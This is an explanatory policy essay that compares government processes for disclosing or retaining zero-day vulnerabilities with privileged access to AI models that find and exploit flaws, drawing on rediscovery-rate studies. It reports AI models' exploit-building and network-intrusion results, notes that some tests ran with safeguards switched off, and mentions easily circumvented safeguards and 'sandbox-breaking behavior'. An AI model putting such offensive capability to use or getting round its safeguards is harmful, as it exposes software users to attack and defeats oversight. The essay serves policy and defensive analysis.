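# What state policy on keeping zero-day vulnerabilities teaches about privileged access to AI hacking models

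## Zero-days and the AI models that find them

A zero-day is a flaw in software or hardware that the maker does not know about, so no repair exists. For about two decades governments have decided case by case whether to report a zero-day to the maker or keep it for spying and attack. Some of those they kept leaked and did great damage. Since April 2026 AI companies and governments have faced a choice that looks similar. The strongest AI models can find zero-days in bulk and write code to exploit them, and someone has to decide who may use these models and on what terms. How much the older experience helps depends a good deal on what the models have changed, which is easiest to see by following a single flaw from discovery to repair.

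### The life of a flaw

In the first half of 2026, an AI model found a vulnerability in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. A *vulnerability* is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not allow. To use it, an attacker needs an *exploit*, which is working code that takes advantage of the flaw, and the model wrote that too. According to *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, the exploit would have let an attacker forge security certificates and, for example, put up a copy of a bank's website that visitors could not tell from the real one.

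Finding vulnerabilities and building exploits are separate skills, as the research group Epoch AI points out, and an attack needs both. Many vulnerabilities never become exploits. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a vulnerability in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, that human reviewers and automated tests had missed for 16 years. They thought it would be hard to exploit. Modern browsers and operating systems have several layers of protection, and breaking through one is seldom enough, so attackers combine several vulnerabilities in an *exploit chain*.

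A finder who wants the flaw fixed tells the software's maker. This is called *disclosure*. The maker confirms the flaw, then writes and releases a *patch* (a corrected piece of the program), as the maintainers of wolfSSL have done. By custom, the finder publishes the details 90 days after disclosure or about 45 days after the patch, whichever comes first, so that users have time to protect themselves.

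A patch closes a flaw only on the machines where it is installed. A vulnerability that is public or patched, but still open on machines that have not been updated, is called an *N-day*. Releasing a patch makes the flaw more dangerous in one respect, because attackers can compare the old code with the new and see what the maker changed. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, attribute a large share of real-world harm to N-days. For the Firefox patches they studied, the fix appeared in public source code a median of 19 days before the release that included it, and Firefox is quick by industry standards. Microsoft's automatic patching service for Windows typically takes a week to offer a patch to 90% of an organisation's machines and forces a restart only on day 11. Industrial controllers and medical devices can stay vulnerable far longer, because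 their owners can rarely take them out of service. These delays used to be tolerable because working back from a patch to an exploit was slow. In a 2020 analysis by the security firm Mandiant, attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities.

### Who looks for flaws

Makers search their own products for flaws and patch what they find. Independent researchers also search those products. Some report flaws to the maker, often for a reward called a bug bounty, and some sell exploits to an *exploit broker*, a company that resells them, mostly to governments. Intelligence agencies, militaries and police forces employ their own searchers and hire contractors. Their position is awkward because the same government has to protect its country's computers and wants to get into other people's. A government's decision to keep a zero-day for its own use is *retention*, and the flaws it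 keeps are its *stockpile*. Criminals usually don't need zero-days because so many machines lack patches for publicly known flaws.

All of them were short of people. Xiao and colleagues say the scarce skill that most limited N-day exploits was reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program functions. The same shortage presumably limited how many zero-days anyone could find and stockpile.

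### Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model, on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to hack. They say the ability came with general improvements in coding and reasoning, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. If that is right, a developer probably cannot build a model that is good at repairing flaws without also making it good at hacking.

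The best-known result concerns Firefox. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of vulnerabilities in the part of Firefox 147 that runs JavaScript, the programming language of web pages, and Mozilla, the browser's maker, had patched them all in the next version. Carlini and colleagues tested how often Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview could turn these vulnerabilities into exploits. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way another 29 times. The figure of 181 counts successful attempts, not separate flaws. The test also used a stand-in for one component of the browser, without the sandbox (the barrier that confines a web page's code) and other defences that a real attacker would have to get past. Even with these limits, Mythos Preview did far better than Opus 4.6 on the same task.

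A broader test on about a thousand open-source projects had a similar result. The team ran the models on roughly 7,000 entry points into these programs and graded the worst crash each could cause, from level 1 (a basic crash) to level 5 (complete control of what the program does next). Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 each reached level 3 once and never went higher. Mythos Preview reached level 5 on ten fully patched programs.

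A model may do well on a known flaw because the answer was in its training data, so the team tested for zero-days, which could not have been in that data. A copy of the model, cut off from the internet, received a program with its source code and a short request to find a vulnerability. It read the code, guessed where flaws might be, ran the program to check, and wrote a report. Each copy focused on a different file, starting with the most promising ones, and a final copy filtered out reports that were correct but trivial. Within weeks, this process found vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

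Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched and Anthropic withheld the details. Expert contractors hired by Anthropic reviewed 198 reports by hand and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. Mozilla provided firmer support, finding and fixing 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release while testing the model. The model also sometimes failed. For example, it found a serious flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' workloads apart but could not produce a working exploit for it.

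Who can do this work may matter as much as how much gets done. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to spend the night looking for a way to run code on someone else's machine, and they had a complete exploit the next morning.

In June Xiao and colleagues measured how fast a model can work back from a patch to an exploit. Given 18 recent Firefox patches, Mythos Preview built exploits for eight of the flaws in about 12 hours, the first in just under an hour. Opus 4.8, a newer public model running with its safeguards off, built two. Given 21 patches for the core of Windows, without source code, Mythos Preview produced eight complete exploit chains that raised an ordinary user to full control of the machine. No other model in the test produced any. The Firefox exploits again worked against the JavaScript engine alone, and an attacker would still have to choose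 targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Even so, defenders had lost most of the weeks they used to have between a patch and a working exploit.

### Outside tests

The British government's AI Security Institute reports an independent assessment in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In a capture-the-flag challenge, a model has to break into a practice system and retrieve a hidden item. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025. A *cyber range* is a more demanding test in which the model must take over a simulated network step by step. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step range that the institute estimates would take a human 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

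It failed on Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment. A month later, a newer version solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, as Shah reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (2026). The ranges had no defenders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms, so the institute limited its conclusion to small, weakly defended networks that an attacker already has access to.

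Mythos Preview was also less exceptional than its publicity suggested. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of cyber tasks models could complete alone had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then both performed well above that trend. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks to examine whether the claims for Mythos were overblown, and judged the model a major advance in exploit development. Most of those benchmarks measure how well models build exploits, so they are weaker evidence of how well models find flaws.

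### The leading models in December 2026

Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview with Claude Mythos 5 in June and released the current version, Mythos 5.2, in November. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced an arrangement that the company still uses. The public gets Claude Fable, which has safeguards that pass risky requests to a weaker model. Approved organisations get Mythos, which is the same underlying model as Fable with some of those safeguards lifted. These organisations have *privileged access*, which is permission to use a model, or a less restricted version of a model, that is not available to the public. A *frontier cyber model* is one of the strongest models at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities.

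In Anthropic's own test on 1,829 published vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%, as Pogorelec reported in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). These flaws were already public, so the models may have learned some of them in training, which makes Mozilla's experience more telling. Pogorelec quotes Brian Grinstead, a Mozilla engineer whose team has worked closely with Anthropic all year, as saying that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs in Firefox. Grinstead said Mythos 5.2 still roughly doubled the previous version's discovery figures.

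OpenAI's strongest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has the more striking result on whole networks. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on a new range that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model broke through in all 12 runs. Its median time was 15.4 hours and its fastest was 5 hours 18 minutes. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

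Here too there were no active defenders, and the institute had switched off the model's safeguards. A mistake in the set-up also gave the model a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The institute has not yet tested other companies' models on Zero Energy, so the result does not show how Astra compares with Mythos 5.2.

Other developers are not far behind. By October, when Mythos Preview was six months old, Anthropic had found that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 came close to it in exploit tests and that users could easily get around GLM-5.3's safeguards, Abdullahi reported in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (2026).

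Attackers' use of such models is harder to measure than the models' capabilities. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency added that none of the weaknesses in those attacks was new. So far, then, the attackers it describes have used AI mainly to carry out familiar kinds of attack faster and more cheaply.

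### One secret, a store of secrets, and a means of producing them

An exploit works against particular software and stops working on each machine that receives the patch. A government with a stockpile of secret exploits can give up any one of them by telling the software's maker about the flaw, and still keep the rest. A frontier cyber model can produce new exploits. Patching the flaws it has found doesn't stop it from finding more, as Mozilla's successive rounds with Firefox illustrate, and its developer can't make it harmless by disclosing something. Someone who steals a stockpile gets a finite number of flaws, which makers can patch once they learn what was taken, but someone who steals a model's *weights*, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it without the developer and keep finding more.

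Other differences favour the model. Defenders can use it to find flaws they need to fix, whereas a stockpiled exploit protects nobody until its owner discloses the flaw. Developers can also limit access to a model. As long as the weights stay on the developer's computers, the company can vet users, monitor their requests and cut them off, and Fable and Mythos show that it can offer one model on two sets of terms. A government cannot take back an exploit it has handed over. But whoever holds a zero-day found by a model must still decide whether to tell the maker, and governments already have a procedure for that decision.

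## How governments decide whether to disclose or keep a vulnerability

In the United States, several agencies decide together whether to disclose a zero-day or retain it, through the *Vulnerabilities Equities Process* (VEP). The "equities" are each agency's interests in the decision. The current rules are in the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), usually called the VEP charter. The National Security Agency (NSA) has interests on both sides, because it breaks into foreign computers to gather intelligence and also protects the government's most sensitive systems.

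### The case for keeping a flaw and the case for disclosing it

A government that reports a flaw to the software's maker gives up a way into its opponents' computers. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, wrote in the White House blog post *Heartbleed* (2014) that the government may then miss intelligence that would have stopped a terrorist attack or the theft of intellectual property. It may also fail to discover more dangerous flaws that other hackers are already using. According to the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), Rob Joyce, who held the same post under President Trump, argued in 2017 that some adversaries are so capable that their actions might go undetected without such access.

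Militaries and police forces use zero-days too. Jason Healey of Columbia University notes in *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (2016) that the American and Israeli operation that crippled much of Iran's uranium enrichment used four of them. In 2016 the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) paid for a tool based on a zero-day to unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers.

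One argument for disclosure is that friends and enemies now use the same products. During the Cold War the Soviet Union used its own communications technology, so American spies could break it without putting anyone at home at risk. Today a flaw in a popular firewall exposes American companies as much as it exposes a foreign ministry that the NSA wants to spy on. Disclosure also helps because once a flaw is patched, others who have found it can no longer use it. Healey quotes the political scientist Joseph Nye, who argued in 2015 that if the United States disclosed its zero-days after a limited period, it would disarm other countries and criminals as well as itself, without a treaty.

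Nye's argument works only if different countries' stockpiles overlap. Dave Aitel and Matt Tait objected in 2016 that there was no clear evidence that Russian and Chinese agencies used the same zero-days as American ones. If they don't, disclosure deprives the United States of a source of intelligence without weakening its rivals. Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA, was less confident that other countries wouldn't find the same flaws. He told Healey that the agency's people "are not the smartest guys on the planet". Healey added that fewer bugs are better even if the overlap is small. Estimates of how often two parties find the same flaw differ widely. Exploits can also be stolen, as the NSA's Windows exploit EternalBlue was.

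Disclosure may also leave ordinary users worse off, because attackers learn from the patch and some people can't install it soon. In ITPro's *GCHQ opens up about concealing cyber threats from global community*, Ian Levy, then technical director of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gave this as one of two good reasons to stay silent. The other was an overriding intelligence case.

None of this supports a blanket rule. Healey's example of an easy case for retention is a zero-day in a Russian S-400 air defence system, which no American company runs. A flaw in an American firewall that protects critical infrastructure is close to the opposite case. Most disputes presumably fall between the two, and their outcome depends a lot on who takes part in the decision. Mike Tanji, a former analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency, argued that intelligence agencies shouldn't put the security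 of the internet above their own missions. Healey replied that this may be true of the agencies but can't be true of the president, who is responsible for both. That is the main argument for not leaving the decision to the agency that found the flaw.

### From discovery to decision

A flaw enters the VEP if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The charter counts a flaw as newly discovered if the government learned of it after 16 February 2010, when the original policy took effect. The rules cover flaws that government employees or contractors find, and those that foreign partners share. The rules bind only the government, so a company that finds a zero-day, with or without an AI model, has no duty to submit it.

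The agency that holds the flaw sends a description to the VEP's executive secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends either disclosure or retention. The secretariat passes the submission to the other agencies, any of which can claim an equity. If they disagree with the recommendation, their technical experts try to settle the matter with the submitting agency. Unresolved cases go to the Equities Review Board.

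The board normally meets once a month. Its members come from the Office of Management and Budget, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and seven departments: Treasury, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Energy, Defense and Commerce. The NSA and the military's Cyber Command take part through Defense, and the FBI through Justice. Healey counts the military, the intelligence agencies and law enforcement as users of zero-days, and Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security as defenders. Homeland Security also has law enforcement arms, so it can have interests on both sides.

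The National Security Council (NSC), the president's forum for security policy, oversees the process. The board tries to reach consensus and votes if it can't. An agency that loses the vote can take the dispute to more senior officials and, if necessary, to the president.

Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, sets out the deadlines:

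| Step | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the other agencies about a submitted flaw | NSA secretariat | 1 business day |
| Claim an equity | Other agencies | 5 days |
| Tell the maker, after a decision to disclose | Agency that found the flaw | 7 business days |
| Reconsider a retained flaw | Review board | Every year |
| Reconsider a retained flaw that others are exploiting | Review board | 1 business day |

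The yearly reviews continue until the board decides to disclose the flaw, the maker patches it or it becomes public some other way.

The board also has options between disclosure and retention. It can give selected organisations advice on protecting themselves without describing the flaw, or warn allied governments in secret. It can also restrict how American agencies use the flaw, or inform the maker by "indirect means", a phrase the White House did not explain.

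### The criteria

The charter makes disclosure the default unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. An annex sorts the considerations into four groups.

The longest group of criteria concerns defence. Members consider how widely people use the product, how likely attackers are to find the flaw, and how much harm it could do. They also ask whether a patch is possible, and whether enough users would install it to outweigh the help its release would give attackers.

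Another group of considerations concerns intelligence, law enforcement and military operations. The board looks at how valuable the flaw is against important targets, whether agencies could get the same result another way, and whether disclosure would reveal secret sources or methods.

The last two groups are much shorter. They cover the damage to the government's relations with industry and with other countries if it came out that the government had known about the flaw.

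The annex has no weights or scoring system. Katie Moussouris, a former senior security strategist at Microsoft, told Zetter that no reliable formula exists. Microsoft may know how many direct customers run a piece of vulnerable code, but it has a much harder time finding out how many other companies have built that code into medical devices or banking machines. "If even the vendors themselves would have a hard time gauging relative risk," she asked, how is the government supposed to do it? An intelligence agency can more easily show how valuable a flaw is to its work, because it can point to particular targets. That probably gives the case for keeping the flaw secret an advantage in discussion, even with a rule that favours disclosure.

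### How a purchased exploit can escape review

Agencies don't have to submit every flaw. The charter makes exceptions for partner agreements and sensitive operations, and a classified annex lists the detailed categories. According to Zero Day, the exceptions cover flaws that an agency bought under a non-disclosure agreement and flaws that a foreign agency shared under a memorandum of understanding. Agencies must still report exempt flaws to the board's chair, and the other members learn how many each agency has.

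The FBI's iPhone purchase in 2016, a year before the charter, shows how this can work. The FBI paid a reported six-figure sum to use a tool, but did not buy the rights to the underlying flaw or an explanation of how the tool worked. Its contract included a non-disclosure agreement that barred it from finding out. James Comey, the FBI's director, said the bureau did this to save money. Officials then decided that a review would be pointless because the FBI understood so little about the flaw. Inglis, the former NSA deputy director, thought the case should still have gone to the board. Healey warned that any agency could use the same loophole, even for a flaw in software that the whole economy depends on.

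The reason sellers ask for these agreements makes the exception look worse. Zetter explains that a seller needs one if it wants to sell the same zero-day to other customers. So the flaws that the board never reviews probably include many that somebody else already has, and the argument about overlapping stockpiles is strongest for those flaws.

### How the White House took over the decision

The NSA was reviewing flaws long before the VEP. Dickie George, who retired from the agency in 2011, said that he had been responsible for disclosing serious bugs to companies since the 1990s. He told Government Technology that anyone at the NSA who found a flaw in a product had to report it to an internal review board, and that companies wanted detailed evidence before they would believe there was a problem. The NSA's director made the final decision, and other departments had no formal say.

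In 2008 President Bush ordered a joint plan for the government's offensive cyber capabilities, which led to a government-wide policy in 2010. The U.S. government (2015) released a redacted copy in response to a lawsuit by the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group. The policy states that there had been no "comprehensive common policy" before. It gave other departments seats on a review board chaired by the NSA.

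The VEP had little effect for its first few years. Daniel told Zetter that the NSA was reviewing the vulnerabilities it found and following the policy internally, but that cases weren't reaching the NSC, which had no robust process for handling them. A former NSC staff member told Healey that the VEP was "dormant".

This changed only after two public controversies. The first began in 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked documents about the agency's surveillance. A review group that Obama appointed then recommended that the government get zero-days patched quickly. In rare cases the government could use one briefly, but only after senior officials from all the departments concerned had reviewed the decision. Obama accepted the recommendation in January 2014, but the new policy stayed classified.

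In April 2014 researchers announced Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL library that websites use for encryption. Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and had regularly used it. The government denied this. To make the denial more credible, officials revealed that they had a formal review process. The National Security Council (NSC) said the government should disclose flaws unless there was "a clear national security or law enforcement need" (*NSC backs disclosing software vulnerabilities*, 2014).

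Two weeks later Daniel published nine questions he wanted answered whenever an agency proposed to keep a flaw. Five were about the danger: how dependent important systems were on the affected product, how serious the risk was without a patch, how much harm an enemy could do, whether the government would notice someone else exploiting the flaw, and how likely someone else was to discover it. Three were about the need for the flaw, including whether agencies could use it for a short time and then disclose it. The last was about whether anyone could patch or otherwise mitigate it. Daniel now chaired the board in place of the NSA.

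The 2017 charter made the rules public and filled some gaps. Healey found that under the earlier policy, an agency with permission to keep a flaw could keep using it indefinitely, even if the risk changed. The charter introduced the annual review. Healey had also endorsed proposals by two former NSC officials, Rob Knake and Ari Schwartz, to move the secretariat from the NSA to Homeland Security and to turn the policy into an executive order. The White House did neither. Healey also wanted to remove the exception for non-disclosure agreements, but the White House kept it.

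### What the 91 percent figure leaves out

For years the main evidence that the government really favoured disclosure was a single percentage. In October 2015 the NSA's *Discovering IT Problems, Developing Solutions, Sharing Expertise* (2015) reported that the agency had "historically" disclosed more than 91% of flaws. Nextgov's *NSA chief says agency discloses '91 percent' of zero day bugs* (2015) presented this as the rate for the previous year, but the NSA did not specify a period.

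The agency didn't give the number of flaws behind the percentage or separate serious flaws from minor ones. Chaouki Bekrar, founder of the exploit broker Zerodium, pointed out that reporting flaws nobody can exploit is an easy way to improve the statistics. Bekrar had a commercial interest in the subject, but he was right that a count gives every flaw equal weight.

The percentage also covers only products made or used in the United States that had gone through the NSA's internal review. A senior NSA official told Healey in 2016 that the retained share left out flaws the agency considered trivial and flaws in outdated software that its maker no longer updated. The remaining 9% included flaws that makers had fixed before the NSA could tell them, which makes the agency look less open than it was.

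The most important omission is probably how long the NSA kept each flaw before disclosing it. Current and former officials said the NSA often used a flaw in its own attacks before disclosing it, according to The Japan Times' *NSA says usually discloses software vulnerabilities* (2015). Daniel's question about using a flaw for a short period shows that this was an accepted option. A flaw that the NSA used for a year and then reported would count as disclosed, even though the software's users had been unprotected for that year.

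### How large the stockpile might be

Healey and a class of graduate students tried to work out how many flaws the government kept, counting only those in products from the United States and its allies. Their best estimate was that the government had retained dozens a year before the 2014 reform and fewer than ten a year since. They put the total stockpile in 2016 at dozens, and found it hard to reach a figure much higher than 50 or 60. Many experts had guessed hundreds or thousands.

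Healey's estimate for the years before 2014 starts from a leaked budget that gave the NSA $25.1 million to buy vulnerabilities. At $100,000 each, that would buy about 250. Healey assumed the NSA disclosed 91% of them, leaving about 25. He then assumed that the NSA found a similar number itself and that other agencies bought a similar number, for a total of about 75 retained flaws a year. At higher and probably more realistic prices, the budget would buy 44 flaws in commercial products from the United States and its allies, and the total would fall to about 15.

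Healey's estimate is weakest where it applies the NSA's 91% disclosure figure to purchased flaws. The NSA would have little reason to pay for a flaw and then usually disclose it. If it kept every flaw it bought, it would retain between 44 and 250 purchased flaws a year on the same budget. Healey acknowledged that the true number could be in the low hundreds, partly because people might doubt the NSA's percentage.

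The estimate for the years after 2014 has better support. In 2016, journalists reported, based on leaked information, that the White House had reviewed about 100 flaws in one year, probably 2015, and kept only about two. A former NSC staff member who had worked on the VEP later cited the same number in his own articles. Healey also noted that researchers had caught only 40 to 54 zero-days in use anywhere in 2015, and reasoned that more should have turned up if several governments were each keeping dozens. This is weaker evidence, because a spy agency that uses a flaw sparingly may never be caught.

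To estimate the total stockpile from yearly numbers, Healey had to guess how fast it shrinks. He assumed that the government uses up half of it each year, that makers or other hackers find another quarter, and that an unused zero-day has a half-life of about 12 months. A 2017 study by the research organisation RAND, which Zetter cites, found that one set of zero-days generally lasted seven years or more. Lifespans that long would raise the total, but by how much depends on his other guesses.

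In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released a cache of what were almost certainly NSA tools, including zero-days in widely used American firewalls. Healey kept to his estimate, calculating that even if the cache held only 2% of the NSA's zero-days, the total would be about 100. He also noted that the tools dated from 2013, before the White House took over the process. His figures are therefore weak evidence of how the government behaves now, and no outsider has had the data to update them properly.

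### The one published annual count

To get better numbers, Congress passed a law in 2019 that requires the Director of National Intelligence to send the intelligence committees a classified report every year. The report must include how many flaws agencies submitted, how many they disclosed, and how many they excluded from review. An unclassified appendix must include how many flaws agencies disclosed and how many of those the makers are known to have patched. A 2022 amendment requires the director to publish the appendix.

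Only one appendix appears to be public, ODNI's single-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, which Senator Ron Wyden released in early 2025. In fiscal year 2023 the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were reconsiderations from earlier years. The number patched was "unknown", because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information. Zetter says there should be appendices going back to 2018, and none for 2024 or 2025 seems to have come out.

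Zetter reads the ten reconsiderations as flaws that the board had voted to keep in an earlier year. If so, the annual review sometimes changes the outcome, and the government began the year with at least ten zero-days that the board had already reviewed. Nobody outside the government knows how long it had held them, or whether it gave them up because someone else had started using them. Moussouris suggested that in each earlier review the board must have decided that the risk had not risen enough to stop using them.

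The count can't show whether disclosure is still the norm, because the appendix does not include the number of flaws retained. If the NSA's old disclosure rate of 91% applied to the 29 new submissions, the government would have kept about three new ones that year. But the count of 39 is far below the roughly 98 implied by the leaked figures for 2015. The agencies may have found fewer flaws, excluded more from review, or kept a larger share. An aide to Wyden told Zetter that the public also doesn't know how often the agencies that use flaws outvote the ones that defend against them. In the aide's view, even the classified reports don't give Congress enough information to oversee the process.

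Nobody counts how many of the reported flaws get patched, either. An agency that doesn't check what happened after it reported a flaw can't know whether its decision made anyone safer.

### The British process and others

Britain's equivalent is run by GCHQ, its signals intelligence agency. GCHQ (2018) and the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, first published the Equities Process in November 2018. The test resembles the American one. GCHQ may keep a flaw if doing so has a "clear and overriding national security benefit", according to *The Equities Process* by IPCO, the office of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, who oversees the intelligence agencies' use of their powers.

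In Britain, a panel of technical experts considers each flaw, and the Equity Board sits above it. The Equities Oversight Committee checks that the process is working and takes the cases that the board refers to it. A senior civil servant, usually from the National Cyber Security Centre, chairs the board, and the centre's chief executive chairs the oversight committee, according to the *Investigatory Powers Commissioner’s Annual Report 2019*. GCHQ reviews every decision within twelve months, or sooner if new evidence appears.

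The United States and Britain differ in who decides. In the United States, the NSA runs the secretariat, but the White House is in charge and the board includes departments that have no interest in hacking. In Britain, the decision stays within GCHQ. Officials from its defensive side chair the process, but they still work for an agency that depends on zero-days for much of its other work.

Britain has stronger outside checks than the United States, which has only the reports to Congress and no outside inspector. GCHQ's director asked the Investigatory Powers Commissioner to oversee the process, at first without any legal basis. The commissioner's office (IPCO) reported that inspectors visited twice in 2019 and recommended changes to how GCHQ makes its decisions. Regulations made this oversight a legal duty from 8 December 2022. But Britain has published little for the public to judge the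 results by. Healey mentions that GCHQ announced in April 2016 that it had disclosed 20 flaws so far that year, which again leaves out the number it kept.

In 2016 Healey knew of no formal review process outside the United States, although perhaps 30 countries were acquiring offensive cyber capabilities. Australia's and Canada's signals intelligence agencies have since published accounts of their procedures, but most countries that buy or develop exploits have not. According to OODA Loop, a task force of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, recommended expanding the review process internationally. China requires technology companies to report flaws in their products to the government.

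### Whether the process still works

There is little public evidence about the VEP after fiscal year 2023. A president can change the process without new legislation, except for the duty to report to Congress. Zetter wrote in early 2025 that the second Trump administration had promised more offensive hacking, which would probably increase the demand for zero-days. Healey told her he could "easily imagine" the default changing, so that agencies would keep a flaw unless there was a reason to disclose it.

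No public document shows that this has happened. An intelligence agency must tell the congressional intelligence committees within 30 days if it significantly changes how it decides which flaws to submit, so some members of Congress may know more. In September 2026, Healey and Daniel argued in *After the Flood* that the number of flaws AI will find requires changes to the process. They evidently believe the process still exists, but Daniel left the White House almost ten years ago. Outsiders can't tell whether the board still meets every month, how many cases it hears or how it votes.

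Even if the board is working as the charter intends, it was set up to handle far fewer flaws than AI models can now find. An executive order in June 2026 directed agencies to assess what AI models can do in cyberattacks but gave no route for disclosing the flaws the models find, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from disclose.io, which promotes vulnerability disclosure. Claude Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by then, according to the same newsletter. If government agencies found a tenth as many with their own model, the board would have ten times as many cases as it reportedly had in 2015.

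## How long a secret vulnerability stays secret

Before the government keeps a flaw secret, the VEP's review board has to judge the likelihood of *rediscovery*, which is when someone else independently finds the same flaw. Secrecy does no harm if nobody else ever finds the flaw and nobody leaks it, but if a rival finds it a month later, the government has left its own country open to attack in return for a month of spying.

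Nobody can predict when, or whether, someone else will find a particular flaw. Heartbleed was in OpenSSL for years before a Google researcher and the Finnish security firm Codenomicon found it within days of each other. It should be possible to estimate a rate of rediscovery across many flaws, but two studies from 2017 arrived at very different figures.

### RAND's study of a private collection

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) studied 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The data came from a private research group, which they call BUSBY, and outsiders almost never see data of this kind. They thought the collection was fairly similar to what a capable government might hold. For each exploit, they checked whether the underlying flaw had become public by March 2016.

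By then 83 of the flaws (40%) were public. Another 79 were still secret, including 13 in products that their makers no longer updated. In 21 cases the maker had rewritten the code and removed the flaw, apparently without noticing it. The status of the other 24 was uncertain.

To estimate how long flaws stay secret, Ablon and Bogart used 127 exploits that had a known discovery date and were clearly either secret or public. Many were still secret when the study ended, so averaging only the completed lifespans would have given too low a figure. They therefore used survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Half of the flaws became public within about 5.1 years. A quarter stayed secret for less than 1.5 years and another quarter for more than 9.5. The average was 6.9 years, but this figure relies on a projection of how long the remaining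 flaws would stay secret.

Ablon and Bogart also calculated a *collision rate*, the share of an agency's stockpiled flaws that become public between checks, assuming the agency discards the public ones at each check. The median was about 5.7% with yearly checks and 0.87% with checks every 90 days. The yearly rate varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.8 percentage points.

The researchers looked for features that predicted how long a vulnerability stayed secret, such as the type of flaw, the platform, and whether the source code was open. None had a statistically significant effect, although a real effect could easily go undetected in a sample of 127. BUSBY had also bought nine exploits from outsiders. Seven of these became public, after an average of only 1.4 years. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the concern that a seller may offer the same flaw to several customers.

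Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out a more basic limitation of the study. The study measures how often secret flaws become public, but critics of retention worry most about rivals who find a flaw and keep quiet, and those discoveries would not appear in RAND's data. The collision rate also includes many helpful discoveries, since 69 of the 83 public flaws came out with a security patch, which is the result that disclosure is meant to achieve. Ablon, in a talk also called *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, said it would be ideal to compare several private collections.

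### Duplicate reports to software makers

In *Taking Stock* (2017), Herr, Schneier and Morris used software projects' records of reported flaws to count the serious vulnerabilities that at least two parties had reported independently. For example, a member of the Chrome community reported one Chrome flaw to Google on 3 February 2011, and someone at Microsoft reported it 11 days later.

| Software | Period | Vulnerabilities | Reported more than once | Share |
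|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures come from a revision in October 2017. In the original version, published that July, Herr and colleagues reported a rediscovery rate of 15% to 20% a year, based on more than 4,300 vulnerabilities. They lowered it after finding that many of the Chrome duplicates came from Google's automatic testing system or from one person reporting the same flaw twice. They also dropped an estimate that rediscovery of the NSA's secret flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year.

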